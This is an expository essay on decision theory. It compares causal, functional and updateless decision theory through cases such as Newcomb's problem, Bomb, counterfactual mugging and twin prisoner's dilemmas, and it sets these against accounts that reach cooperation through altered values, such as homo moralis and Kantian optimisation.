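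Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal decision theory (CDT) requires agents to imagine something impossible, namely acting differently while their decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that this misdescribes CDT, because a causal decision theorist who considers taking one box imagines a situation in which her decision function returns "take one box".

Schwarz also asks why an agent couldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents are possible, so she wouldn't be supposing anything impossible. A predictor who had studied such an agent would have forecast A, so this supposition seems to give FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem and blackmail. It would also bring FDT close to Gauthier's constrained maximisation and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which Schwarz says it already resembles.

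Supposing that Twinky were a different kind of person gives her no reason to imagine a stranger on another planet acting differently, even if the stranger happens to compute the same function. This is a drawback for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want subjunctive dependence to hold even between species that developed the same decision theory independently. It gives them a reason to make the supposition about the function itself instead.

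### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it get more utility. In the blackmail case, this is true in the left-hand column of the table and false in the right-hand column. Defenders point out that agents who would refuse rarely receive the threat. Schwarz agrees that selfish agents often do better on average if they follow FDT, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would instead ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they arose. On that test, he thinks selfish agents generally do better with CDT, though he admits he can't prove his test is the better one.

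No decision theory does best in every problem, because someone could always reward or punish agents for following a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem. They concede that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone punishes anyone who makes the same choice that a copy of a particular FDT agent would make. That agent is always punished and other agents may not be, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

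Schwarz finds a deeper problem with the word "depends". A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. Calling the problem fair assumes that the contents depend on the agent's choice in FDT's sense. The test of results therefore assumes an answer to the supposition question, so it can't settle that question.

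In Schwarz's *Procreation* case, agents who follow FDT seem to do worse. A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather have a miserable life than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have been born. So if she follows FDT, she has the child.

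Suppose a good life is worth 10 to her, a miserable life 8, and never existing 0. Let m be the probability that her father's choice depended on the same output as hers, and assume that if it didn't, he would have had her anyway. Having a child has an expected value of 8, and not having one has an expected value of 10(1 − m), so under FDT she has the child if m is above 20%. Under CDT she takes her existence for granted, so she has no child and gets 10.

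One objection is that this compares agents in different circumstances. The woman who follows FDT has a father who shares her theory, and the woman who follows CDT doesn't. If both had fathers who shared their theories, and having a child would have made the fathers miserable too, the father who followed CDT wouldn't have had a daughter. Another objection is that the father's choice can't have been the same. For it to be the same, his existence would also have had to depend on his own father's choice, and so on back through the generations. Otherwise, he had no such reason to have a child.

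Schwarz answers that the woman only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice, and she could be wrong. This avoids the paradox, but the first objection still has some force, because his comparison changes the father as well as the daughter. But the objection doesn't make FDT's advice to her more appealing. Her own disposition had no effect on whether she was born, and she already knows that she was.

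### Bomb

In a higher-stakes case from MacAskill, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the prediction was "right". The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

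Under FDT, she takes the left box. If her function returns "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the box, so she pays nothing, whereas returning "right" costs her $100. With an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, "left" has the higher expected value as long as she values her life at less than $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should take the best one. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle. FDT's recommendation here looks terrible, and no future benefit could make up for it.

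One reply to him points out that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, the predictor learned only what the agent does when she sees no bomb. The real agent can then take the right box when she sees a bomb without changing what she does when she sees none, and FDT permits this. The objection works only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

Another reply defends taking the left box even then, on the grounds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that their behaviour should be judged by the probabilities in that account. By those probabilities, a policy of taking the left box nearly always saves $100 and extremely rarely leads to burning to death. This explains why someone might want to have the policy, but only someone who already rejects Guaranteed Payoffs can accept it as a reason for taking the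 left box.

### Which function does a brain compute?

FDT also requires a fact about which function a person or a predictor is computing, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign's meaning is reversed in that country, and different functions if it means what it means to us. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which function they compute. If so, a predictor computes the same function as an agent only under some interpretations of the agent's brain.

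A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies with the philosopher David Chalmers's account, on which a system carries out a computation if its parts interact in a way that matches the computation's structure. On this account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. MacAskill anticipates such accounts and objects that they usually imply that a system runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she considered an option. Chalmers's requirement about how the parts interact should make such coincidental matches rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

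A predictor may also succeed without computing anything like the agent's function. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. FDT then seems to treat the connection as a mere correlation, so the agent takes both boxes. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this. MacAskill answers that they would lose much of their motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. EDT's case for one-boxing doesn't depend on that, but Yudkowsky and Soares never held that every correlation matters, and they reject paying in the termite case for that reason.

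FDT is harder to apply when a predictor uses a rough model that resembles the agent's function without being the same. Applying it requires knowing whether the model would have given a different answer if the agent's function had. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that there is no fact about this, since the question concerns how one mathematical function would differ if another did. To treat dependence as a matter of degree, FDT would need a measure of how far one function's output depends on another's, and nobody has supplied one. Twinky's m can't serve as that measure, because it was the probability that her clone computes exactly her function, and a rough model certainly doesn't compute the agent's function exactly.

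### A theory of commitments or of rational acts

Before the prediction in Bomb, an agent who follows CDT would pay almost $100 to commit herself to taking the left box, and she would also pay to commit herself to refusing blackmail. So followers of CDT and FDT can agree about which commitments are worth having but disagree about what to do once they face the bomb or the threat.

MacAskill suggests that CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask a different question, which is what decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life. MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts, dispositions and everything else. Confessing could then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though an agent whose disposition others can detect, or who will meet them again, does better to be the kind of person who stays silent. Schwarz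 similarly distinguishes the rational choice from the design an engineer would give an agent, and adds that the engineer could change the agent's values instead of her decision rule. This design question matters in practice for computer programs, which Yudkowsky and Soares note are easier to copy and predict than people.

This reading removes much of the apparent conflict, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject the division and offer FDT as a principle for action. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act predictably as if one had. They also think a correct theory should endorse its own use, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their daughter for her to do well in life.

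MacAskill replies that the best theory for his daughter to follow would depend on her circumstances. If he knew what was in the opaque box and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. He adds that no human brain could do the calculations that any of these theories requires at every moment, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules.

FDT and CDT can also disagree about designs. Suppose an engineer who follows CDT is building an agent to face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor hasn't yet examined the design, the engineer builds an agent who takes one box. If the predictor has already filled the boxes based on an earlier forecast, the engineer can no longer affect their contents, so she builds an agent who takes both. An engineer who follows FDT builds a one-boxer in either case, as long as the forecast depended on the same function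 as her choice of design does. Which design does better depends on what we suppose would be different if the engineer chose another design, and CDT and FDT disagree about that just as they do about acts.

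## Updateless decision theory and the values of the earlier standpoint

In FDT's formula, the agent sets the output of her decision function for a single observation. Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), she chooses a *policy*, a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She picks the policy that looks best from a standpoint before her observations, then takes the action it assigns to what she has observed.

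Updateless decision theory and its best-known test case both come from the online forum LessWrong. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's test case to March 2009 and Wei Dai's theory to August of that year. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai treats the agent as a program that takes an input x, consisting of all her memories and sensory data, and returns an action. He treats the world as a larger program that runs hers. Her choice of action determines how every world that runs her program on x will go.

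McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for two versions, both due to Dai. In the notation used so far, the later version scores a policy π as

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × u(h)

where h is a complete history of the world and P(h | π) is the probability, from the earlier standpoint, that h comes about if the agent's program carries out π. She finds the policy with the highest score and, on observing x, does π(x). Her observation selects an action from the policy but has no effect on the probabilities.

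The original version compares actions for one input at a time, so an agent can fail to coordinate with copies of herself. Suppose a host puts two copies in rooms 1 and 2, each with buttons A and B, and pays each copy $10 if they press different buttons. The copy in room 1 considers only what to press in room 1. If she thinks the other copy is equally likely to press either button, both options have an expected payoff of $5. If the two copies break ties in the same way, they press the same button and get nothing. Under the later version, both copies compare complete policies, choose "A in room 1, B in room 2", and get $10 each.

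An agent who follows UDT still responds to evidence, because a policy can assign different actions to different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each ball comes out, the agent states a probability that it will be red, and more accurate probabilities score better. The best policy starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball, just as ordinary updating would. UDT typically departs from ordinary updating when what the agent would do on observing x affects outcomes in worlds where she never observes x.

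### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives a test case that isolates this departure. Omega, which never lies and can predict what people would do, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She has never heard of this offer before and will never meet Omega again.

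| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying on tails | gains $10,000 | loses $100 | gains $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under UDT, she pays. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse when they face the request, although they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. If it predicts correctly with probability q, the policy of paying is better when (2q − 1) × $10,000 exceeds $100, so q only has to be above 50.5%.

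Paying is harder to defend here than in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the hitchhiker has had the ride she pays for, while this agent pays for a prize she didn't get and never will. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so she can't appeal to another branch of the universe in which she wins. Resolute choice doesn't clearly favour paying, since she never adopted a plan that she could now carry out. Under Gauthier's later test she should refuse, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had a policy of paying.

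A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying Omega seem ordinary with an example. Two lottery tickets remain, one of which will win $10,000. While you are out, a friend buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would pay him back. Another commenter replied that you have a continuing friendship with him and want him to do you such favours again. Neither reason applies to Omega's request.

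A symmetrical version of the case supports treating the agent's two choices as linked, but it doesn't show that she should give any weight to a world she now knows to be unreal. In this version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who would refuse in both gets nothing. The agent doesn't need UDT to get the money, because once she has seen the coin, paying is good evidence that she would have paid on the other side too, so an agent who follows EDT also pays.

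The verdict in the original case also depends on how far back she goes, which the formula for UDT doesn't specify. Suppose a second being gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If she goes back to just before the toss, when she already knew she was dealing with Omega, she should pay. If she goes back to when she might have met either being, with probability p of meeting the second, the policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%.

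### How large the prize has to be

Even with the standpoint fixed, her answer depends on how she scores gambles. Let the heads prize be Z dollars and suppose that Omega predicts perfectly. If her utility is proportional to money and she maximises expected utility, the policy of paying scores

0.5 × Z − 0.5 × 100

so the prize has to be more than $100. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the loss of $100 counts in full, and the improvement from −100 to Z has a weight of 0.25:

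−100 + 0.25 × (Z + 100) = 0.25 × Z − 75

The prize then has to be more than $300. If it is $250, two agents who choose policies from the same standpoint and with the same utility function will give Omega different answers. An agent who maximises expected utility can also be cautious about money. If she has $1,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she needs a prize of just over $111.

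Dai used expected utility in his formula, but called it a "temporary placeholder" for a better way of handling mathematical uncertainty. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant objects more generally that the usual defences of expected utility assume that an agent stops caring about possibilities once she has ruled them out. Hammond's second premise is an assumption of this kind, because it requires her to treat the rest of a decision tree as a new problem. Someone who pays Omega already rejects that premise, so she can't use Hammond's theorem to argue against Buchak's rule.

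### Two descriptions of one payment

One way to describe the agent who pays Omega is that she has ordinary values and an unusual decision procedure. She wants money for herself in the actual world, but she acts on the policy that looked best before the coin toss.

Another possibility is that she still cares about the branch that didn't happen. She accepts that the coin landed tails, but she gives her wealth in the heads world the same weight as her wealth in the actual world. Giving up $100 in the actual world for $10,000 in the heads world is therefore a good bargain, much like sending money to a relative abroad who needs it more.

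Nesov has made a similar point about agents who update in the usual way. Once such an agent has ruled out a possibility, it can no longer affect her choices, so she behaves exactly like someone who has different preferences about it, or none. When she sees tails and refuses to pay, we can say either that her beliefs changed while her values stayed the same, or that she kept her original probabilities and stopped caring about heads.

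What she cares about only partly explains why she pays, though. A CDT agent who cared as much about the heads world as about the tails world would still refuse, because handing over $100 now doesn't cause Omega's prediction in the heads world. To pay, she would also need a supposition rule that links her action to the prediction, such as EDT's or FDT's. So caring about the other branch can replace UDT's answer to the timing question, but not its answer to the supposition question.

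*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* instead describes the agent as paying in order to cooperate with her past self, a reason that lies outside decision theory. This also explains the payment by something like a value, but the value is loyalty to her past self, which she can have without caring what happens in unreal worlds.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers what it means to assign a probability to a possible world. The probability could be one's degree of belief that the world is the only real one or, if all possible worlds are real, that one lives in it. It could also measure how real the world is, or how much one cares about it. On each of these readings, Dai finds the choice of numbers arbitrary before one has observed anything. He leans towards the last reading because arbitrary values are perhaps less of a problem than arbitrary beliefs.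 If probabilities measure care, seeing tails gives the agent no reason to care less about the heads world, so paying Omega needs no special justification.

A commenter objected that he could then choose to care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai answered that the commenter presumably cares about other worlds too, and has no more reason to change this than to change his utility function so that everything has infinite utility. This explains why most people wouldn't start wishful thinking. But it also means that a man who spends his savings on lottery tickets may just care more than other people do about the worlds in which he wins, rather than being wrong about his chances. Most people would say he has made a mistake, which is hard to explain if his probabilities are part of his values.

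### Why divide beliefs from values?

If a number can count either as a belief or as a degree of caring, why distinguish the two? Dai raised this question in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), and thinks it matters because people tend to regard beliefs as objectively right or wrong, and values as much less so.

Differences in probability can offset differences in value when agents bet. One agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely and values a dollar the same in either case. Another thinks the probability of heads is 1/3, but values a dollar twice as much if the coin lands heads. Since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1, both agents give a dollar on heads the same weight as a dollar on tails, so they will accept the same bets. Savage's condition that an outcome is worth the same in every state excludes the second agent. Dai also cites Nesov's more general observation that if a probability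 function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, two probability functions can represent them as well. One can then mix these two functions until it is unclear which represents her beliefs and which represents her values.

Dai tentatively offers two practical answers. Someone with a probability function and a utility function has to update only the probability function when she learns something, whereas someone with two probability functions has to update both. Evolution may also have favoured people who start with similar probabilities and differ mainly in their utilities, because they can share information more easily. If you and I start with the same probabilities and you trust me, I can tell you my conclusion without going through all my evidence.

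Some preferences can't be divided this way. In its general form, Dai's theory assigns utility to a complete list of what happens in each possible world. This utility splits into a probability for each world and a utility for what happens there only if the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in the others. Diamond's mother doesn't meet this condition, because which child she wants to get the treat on tails depends on who gets it on heads. UDT can represent her preference without redescribing the outcomes to include fairness, but it then has no separate number for how likely she thinks tails is.

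Separating beliefs from values is different from separating values from decision rules, but the two are connected. If the weight an agent gives to a world she has ruled out can be one of her values, then whether she should update before choosing depends partly on what she cares about.

### Values from before one had them

The agent who pays Omega only has to imagine not knowing how the coin landed. Some versions of UDT send her back much further, to a time before she knew who or where she was. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that this makes it unclear whose values she should use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

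1. Under UDT, the agent chooses a policy from an earlier state of knowledge, but judges it by her present utility function.
2. She acquired her present values through experience, just as she acquired her present knowledge. If she goes back far enough, she has no clear claim to know what she will care about.
3. So she has to choose from the earlier standpoint without her present utility function. She could choose a policy that takes into account both what she observes and what she turns out to value.
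4. To compare such policies, she would have to add up utilities from the different utility functions she might come to have, and there is no standard way of doing this.
5. She therefore also has to choose a way of forming values, which assigns a utility function to each situation and puts them all on a common scale.
6. She needs some basis for that choice. She can get one by going back to an earlier set of preferences as well, including preferences about how her values should develop. She then chooses the policy and the way of forming values together, so as to satisfy those earlier preferences.

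Suppose someone gives up meat after a year of working on a farm. If she decides from the standpoint she had before that year but keeps her present values, she keeps her concern for animals and forgets everything that led to it. If she returns to her earlier values too, her earlier self, who had never thought about animals, decides what she should eat now. Ngo's last step would take into account her earlier wishes about changing her mind, such as a wish to be moved by what she sees. This resembles Spohn's ranking of future decision situations, which also relies on the agent's present values.

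Ngo first proposed choosing a policy and a way of forming values so that the policy would satisfy the resulting values, but he later withdrew the idea. An agent using this standard could do very well by coming to be delighted with whatever happens. The earlier preferences in the sixth step prevent this.

One critic worried that an agent who reasons in Ngo's way would give up too much for worlds in which she cared about things that are easy to get. Ngo replied that an agent with fixed values already makes similar sacrifices under UDT. In his example, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard in world L, and the reverse is true in world P. An agent who wants only paperclips finds herself in L. Someone who wants only lollipops tells her that, before he knew which world they were in, he committed to giving all his resources to paperclip lovers in P, provided they would give him all of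 theirs in L. He now asks for her resources.

Suppose each of them has one unit of resources, which makes ten of the easy item or one of the hard item, and that the two worlds are equally likely beforehand. Her prospects, in paperclips, are:

| | World L | World P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her resources | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Accept the exchange | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Under UDT she hands everything over, even though she now knows that she is in L and will get no paperclips in return.

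Ngo regards this as basically equivalent to sacrificing something for a version of oneself with different values. But the paperclip lover compares paperclips with paperclips, and an agent who doesn't yet know her own values can't do that. Suppose that in L, she is equally likely to come to love paperclips or lollipops. If she comes to love paperclips, Omega will ask for her resources, and if she comes to love lollipops, Omega will double them, provided she would have handed them over in the other case. Handing them over gives her an even chance of twenty lollipops, while refusing gives her an even chance of one paperclip and an even chance of ten lollipops. If a paperclip is worth k lollipops, handing over the resources is better when k is below 10. But someone has to choose k, and neither the love of paperclips nor the love of lollipops determines it. This is the difficulty in the fourth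 step, which Ngo's example doesn't remove.

Ngo also doesn't think an agent should accept every exchange of this kind. If someone who wanted to maximise pain pointed out that pain was easier to produce than pleasure in this world, and asked for all the agent's resources, Ngo thinks agreeing would be nuts. He can say this consistently if her earlier preferences give no weight to ways of forming values that would lead her to want pain. But those preferences then contain substantial moral views, and Ngo accepts that his version brings UDT closer to an ethical theory.

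### Learned values and fixed values

The same critic argued that UDT can already accommodate an agent who learns what she values. She can aim to maximise "whatever turns out to be valuable" and treat what she learns about it as further observations, which her policy covers like any others.

Ngo objected that nobody observes value directly, so an agent needs some method for getting from her experiences to a utility function. The critic agreed, but answered that once she has a method, she can apply ordinary UDT to its results. Ngo thought this would suit an agent with rigid values better than a person, whose values develop gradually along with her concepts and her way of planning.

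This reply shows that one can keep values and policy formally separate if the method for learning values is fixed in advance. If she has to choose the method, she needs a reason to prefer one to another, and Ngo's question arises again. His own answer has a similar limit, because the agent in the sixth step chooses whatever best satisfies a fixed set of earlier preferences, which is the usual division between values and a rule for choosing. He has given a reason to choose a policy and a way of forming values together, but the two can depend on each other and still be distinct. Ngo also expects them to be inseparable in practice, which needs a separate argument.

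Nesov replied that UDT never allowed for changing values. Its early proponents assumed that an agent has one unchanging set of preferences, separate from what she knows. Going back to an earlier state of knowledge was a way to preserve the preferences she had then. If her "current" utility function differs from those preferences, that is a fault, and the current function plays no part in her choice. The theory usually left out the further complication of an agent who doesn't know her own preferences. Ngo accepted this as an account of UDT's history, but said he was proposing an alternative because it is misleading to suppose that anyone has a utility function from the very beginning.

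Nesov is right about the original theory, and his assumption does no harm in many problems. Someone facing Omega can choose from her standpoint of five minutes ago without losing any of her values. Nesov suggests that agents should often choose a policy in a similar way, from a standpoint with only modestly less knowledge than they have now, and apply it for a limited time. Going back further can help when several agents are each trying to commit first, but they then have less idea of what the policy will be needed for.

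Ngo notes that some knowledge is also hard to set aside. A mathematician can easily imagine not knowing whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, but it is harder for her to imagine not knowing that there are infinitely many primes, because she would have to forget much other mathematics too. Values probably vary in the same way. The former farm worker could set aside a taste for a particular dish and remain much the same person, but her concern for animals may affect how she judges almost everything else.

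## Getting cooperation by changing values and keeping the rule of choice

Functional and updateless decision theory change how Twinky assesses her options and leave her wishes alone. Schwarz would instead keep CDT and change what she cares about. He accepts that it matters when two rational twins each serve five years, since people have probably faced similar situations throughout human evolution. If he had to design an agent for a world like ours, he would make her follow CDT and care what happens to other people. To protect her from blackmail, he would give her enough pride that she would rather ruin herself and her blackmailer than give in.

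### How much concern Twinky needs

According to Schwarz, silence becomes the dominant option if Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. This is almost right. Suppose each year that the clone serves is as bad for Twinky as a years of her own. Her total burden is then:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 + a | 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 10a | 5 + 5a |

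If the clone stays silent, Twinky should too as long as 1 + a is less than 10a, which means that a is above 1/9. A little concern is enough because confessing would shorten her sentence by one year and lengthen the clone's by nine. If the clone confesses, staying silent adds five years to Twinky's sentence and takes five off the clone's, so it is better only if a is above 1. With equal concern (a = 1), the two options tie when the clone confesses, so silence is only *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than confessing and sometimes better.

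People usually care less about others than about themselves. If a is between 1/9 and 1 for both twins, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to stay silent, but also for both to confess. Twinky should stay silent only if her credence that the clone will do so is above

5(1 − a) / 4(1 + a)

which is about 42% if a is 1/2. Her concern has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, like the choice of dispositions in Gauthier's model. Two people can care about each other a good deal and still serve five years each because neither trusts the other to stay silent. Selfish twins who follow FDT and know that they compute the same function don't have this problem.

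Pride works more simply. In the blackmail case, the agent loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she is exposed, so under CDT she refuses if her pride makes giving in worse by more than 90. A blackmailer who can predict her refusal will rarely threaten her.

### Feelings that other people can see

In 1987, the economist Robert Frank asked whether a selfish person who could choose her own utility function would want one with a conscience. He argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve as commitments. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating has a reason to be honest even when she could get away with it, and someone with a temper will retaliate even at a loss. These feelings can benefit the people who have them if others can detect them and they are hard to fake. For example, if the hitchhiker would rather lose $1,000 than feel guilty for breaking her promise, she will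 pay under CDT, and a driver who can tell this will give her a ride.

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) cite a large body of research on how unselfish preferences can benefit the people who have them when others know about them. Preferences for something other than profit can help in business too. When two firms compete over how much to produce, one can earn more profit if its manager's contract rewards sales as well as profit, because the rival expects it to produce more and so produces less.

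In the hitchhiker and blackmail cases, a visible feeling works even if the other person is entirely selfish, because the driver wants to be paid and the blackmailer doesn't want to expose himself for nothing. In the twin dilemma, Twinky's visible concern helps only if the clone cares about her too, since a selfish clone will confess whatever she expects Twinky to do. Frank's other route to cooperation was to let people choose their partners so that honest people could find one another, but the twins can't choose theirs.

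### Doing what one would want everyone to do

Concern for others is not the only change of values that leads to cooperation. Alger and Weibull describe a person they call *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to her own payoff and some weight to what she would get if everyone acted as she does. Let π(x, y) be her payoff when she does x and the other person does y. Her utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

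where k is her *degree of morality*, from 0 to 1. At 0 she is selfish. At 1 she is what Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

Both twins serve one year if they both stay silent and five if they both confess. Twinky's burden, measured in years, is now:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
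|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 | 10 − 9k |
| Twinky confesses | 5k | 5 |

Silence is better than confessing against a silent clone if k is above 1/5, and against a confessing clone if k is above 5/9. If k is between these values, there are again two equilibria. Above 5/9, silence is strictly dominant, which it can't be under equal concern for the clone.

Being moral in this sense is different from caring about others, as an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull shows. The example can be pictured as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, they get nothing. In a country where everyone always goes first, a selfish visitor waits, because 1 is better than nothing, and so does an altruistic visitor. *Homo kantiensis* tosses a coin, because that would be best if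 everyone did it. The local driver gets 2 from meeting the selfish visitor but only 1 on average from meeting the moral one, and so would rather meet the selfish one.

The economist John Roemer put the same Kantian idea into the decision rule. Someone who practises his *Kantian optimisation* has ordinary selfish payoffs, but she picks the act she would most like everyone to choose, rather than the one that is best for her given what others do. Twinky compares one year with five and stays silent. When two people are in the same position, Roemer's agent and *homo kantiensis* both choose the x that makes π(x, x) as large as possible, so their choices in such games can't show whether their morality lies in their values or their rule.

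*Homo moralis* and functional decision theory match in a similar way. A selfish Twinky who follows FDT stays silent if m, the probability that the clone computes her function, is above 3/7, assuming that a clone that doesn't compute it is equally likely to stay silent or not. A *homo moralis* who follows CDT and thinks the clone is equally likely to stay silent or not stays silent if k is above 3/7. For any chance of silence that both agents assume, the two calculations are the same except that k, which is a taste, replaces m, which is a belief about the clone.

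### Which preferences would survive

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would spread if payoffs alone determined how many successors each type of person had. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs. Each person maximises her own utility, whatever it consists of, and has correct beliefs about how common each type is and how it behaves. The two people in a pair face the same choice, or are equally likely to have either role. They can't see each other's preferences or choose their partners, so Frank's mechanisms have no effect.

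However, people of the same type may meet more often than chance would predict. The *index of assortativity*, σ, is the probability that someone of a very rare type meets another person of that type. If each child takes her preferences from one parent at random, σ is 1/2 for siblings. It can also be positive for unrelated people. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with a hundred students per class, where a new ethics course influences forty students in one class. If half of all graduates go into business with a classmate, σ is about 0.2.

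Their main result is that a *homo moralis* with k equal to σ is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that if everyone has these preferences, a small group of newcomers who behave differently will get lower payoffs. The proof assumes that *homo moralis* has a single best reply whenever the others behave as she does in equilibrium. The second half of the result is that any type that settles on one behaviour will get lower payoffs than some type of newcomer, unless a *homo moralis* with k equal to σ could settle on that behaviour too. This half assumes that for every possible behaviour, some type always engages in it.

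The twin dilemma shows why k should match σ. If everyone confesses, each serves five years. A rare type that always stays silent serves one year when it meets its own kind and ten otherwise, averaging 10 − 9σ years, which is below five only if σ is above 5/9. If everyone stays silent, each serves one year. A rare type that always confesses then averages 5σ years, which is more than one only if σ is above 1/5. These two thresholds are the same as before.

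With siblings, σ falls between the thresholds, so either confessing or silence can persist. Confessing can persist because silent newcomers in a population that confesses would average 5.5 years in prison. By the theorem, a degree of morality of 1/2 is stable among siblings, but this doesn't imply that they will cooperate. It also doesn't imply that selfishness would die out in this game, because selfish siblings confess and moral siblings may too.

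The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) Schwarz recommends, had already stressed the importance of such correlations. When individuals tend to meet others of their own type, calculating how well a behaviour does requires the probability of meeting each type *given* one's own type. EDT uses conditional probabilities in the same way to assess acts. Natural selection can therefore spread behaviour that would be irrational for a selfish agent under CDT. A suitable taste can make people behave this way even if they follow CDT.

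This taste can vary between settings. Alger and Weibull expect a person to be quite moral within her family and quite selfish in a market, because relatives are more likely than traders to share her type. If people can recognise each other's group, and new preferences arise within a single group, the model predicts no morality at all between groups. The taste then depends on evidence about whom one is dealing with, which makes it more like FDT's m.

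### Where values and rules come apart

One way to tell a taste from a rule is to give Twinky more information about the other prisoner. An agent who follows FDT changes m when she learns something relevant, but an agent with a fixed taste keeps m the same. Suppose the other prisoner is a stranger who has already signed a confession, or who has already sworn to stay silent and will keep her word. The stranger's choice doesn't depend on Twinky's decision function in either case.

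| | Exact copy | Certain to confess | Certain to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, follows CDT | Confesses | Confesses | Confesses |
| Selfish, follows FDT | Silent | Confesses | Confesses |
| Follows CDT, a = 1/2 | Silent if she expects silence | Confesses | Silent |
| Follows CDT, a above 1 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Follows CDT, k = 0.6 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

A strong altruist stays silent even when she knows the stranger has confessed, and serves ten years to spare the stranger five. A selfish agent who follows FDT confesses in that case, and so does a moderate altruist. If the stranger stays silent, the moderate altruist stays silent too, while the selfish FDT agent still confesses.

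No fixed amount of concern reproduces all of FDT's choices. If a is 1/9 or less, an agent who follows CDT has no reason to stay silent with her copy. If a is higher, she also stays silent with a stranger who is certain to stay silent, whereas a selfish agent who follows FDT confesses and goes free. The same argument works for k, with 1/5 in place of 1/9. k could instead vary with the evidence about how the other person reasons, but it would then be hard to distinguish from a belief.

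Newcomb's problem is a harder test. Schwarz admits that his caring agent still takes both boxes, because nobody else's welfare is at stake. He thinks this hardly matters, since such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours. But one could try giving her a taste for one-boxing. Let the transparent box hold S dollars, the opaque box L dollars or nothing, and the predictor's accuracy be q. An agent who maximises expected money under EDT, or under FDT if the predictor models her decision function, takes one box if

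(2q − 1) × L > S

An agent who follows CDT takes one box if her taste for doing so is worth more than S, the amount in the transparent box. If that taste is worth $1,500, she gets the usual problem right, where S is $1,000. But if the transparent box holds $2,000, she takes both boxes and probably misses out on the million. If the predictor is only guessing, she takes one box and gives up $1,000 for nothing.

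Pride has the same weakness. An agent who dislikes giving in as much as losing 95 will refuse to pay 10 to avoid a loss of 100. If both amounts are ten times larger, paying feels like a loss of 195 and exposure is a loss of 1,000, so she pays, and a good predictor will threaten her. FDT still favours refusing if the blackmailer's error rate remains 1%. If the blackmailer instead errs 20% of the time, FDT favours paying the original demand of 10, but the proud agent still refuses.

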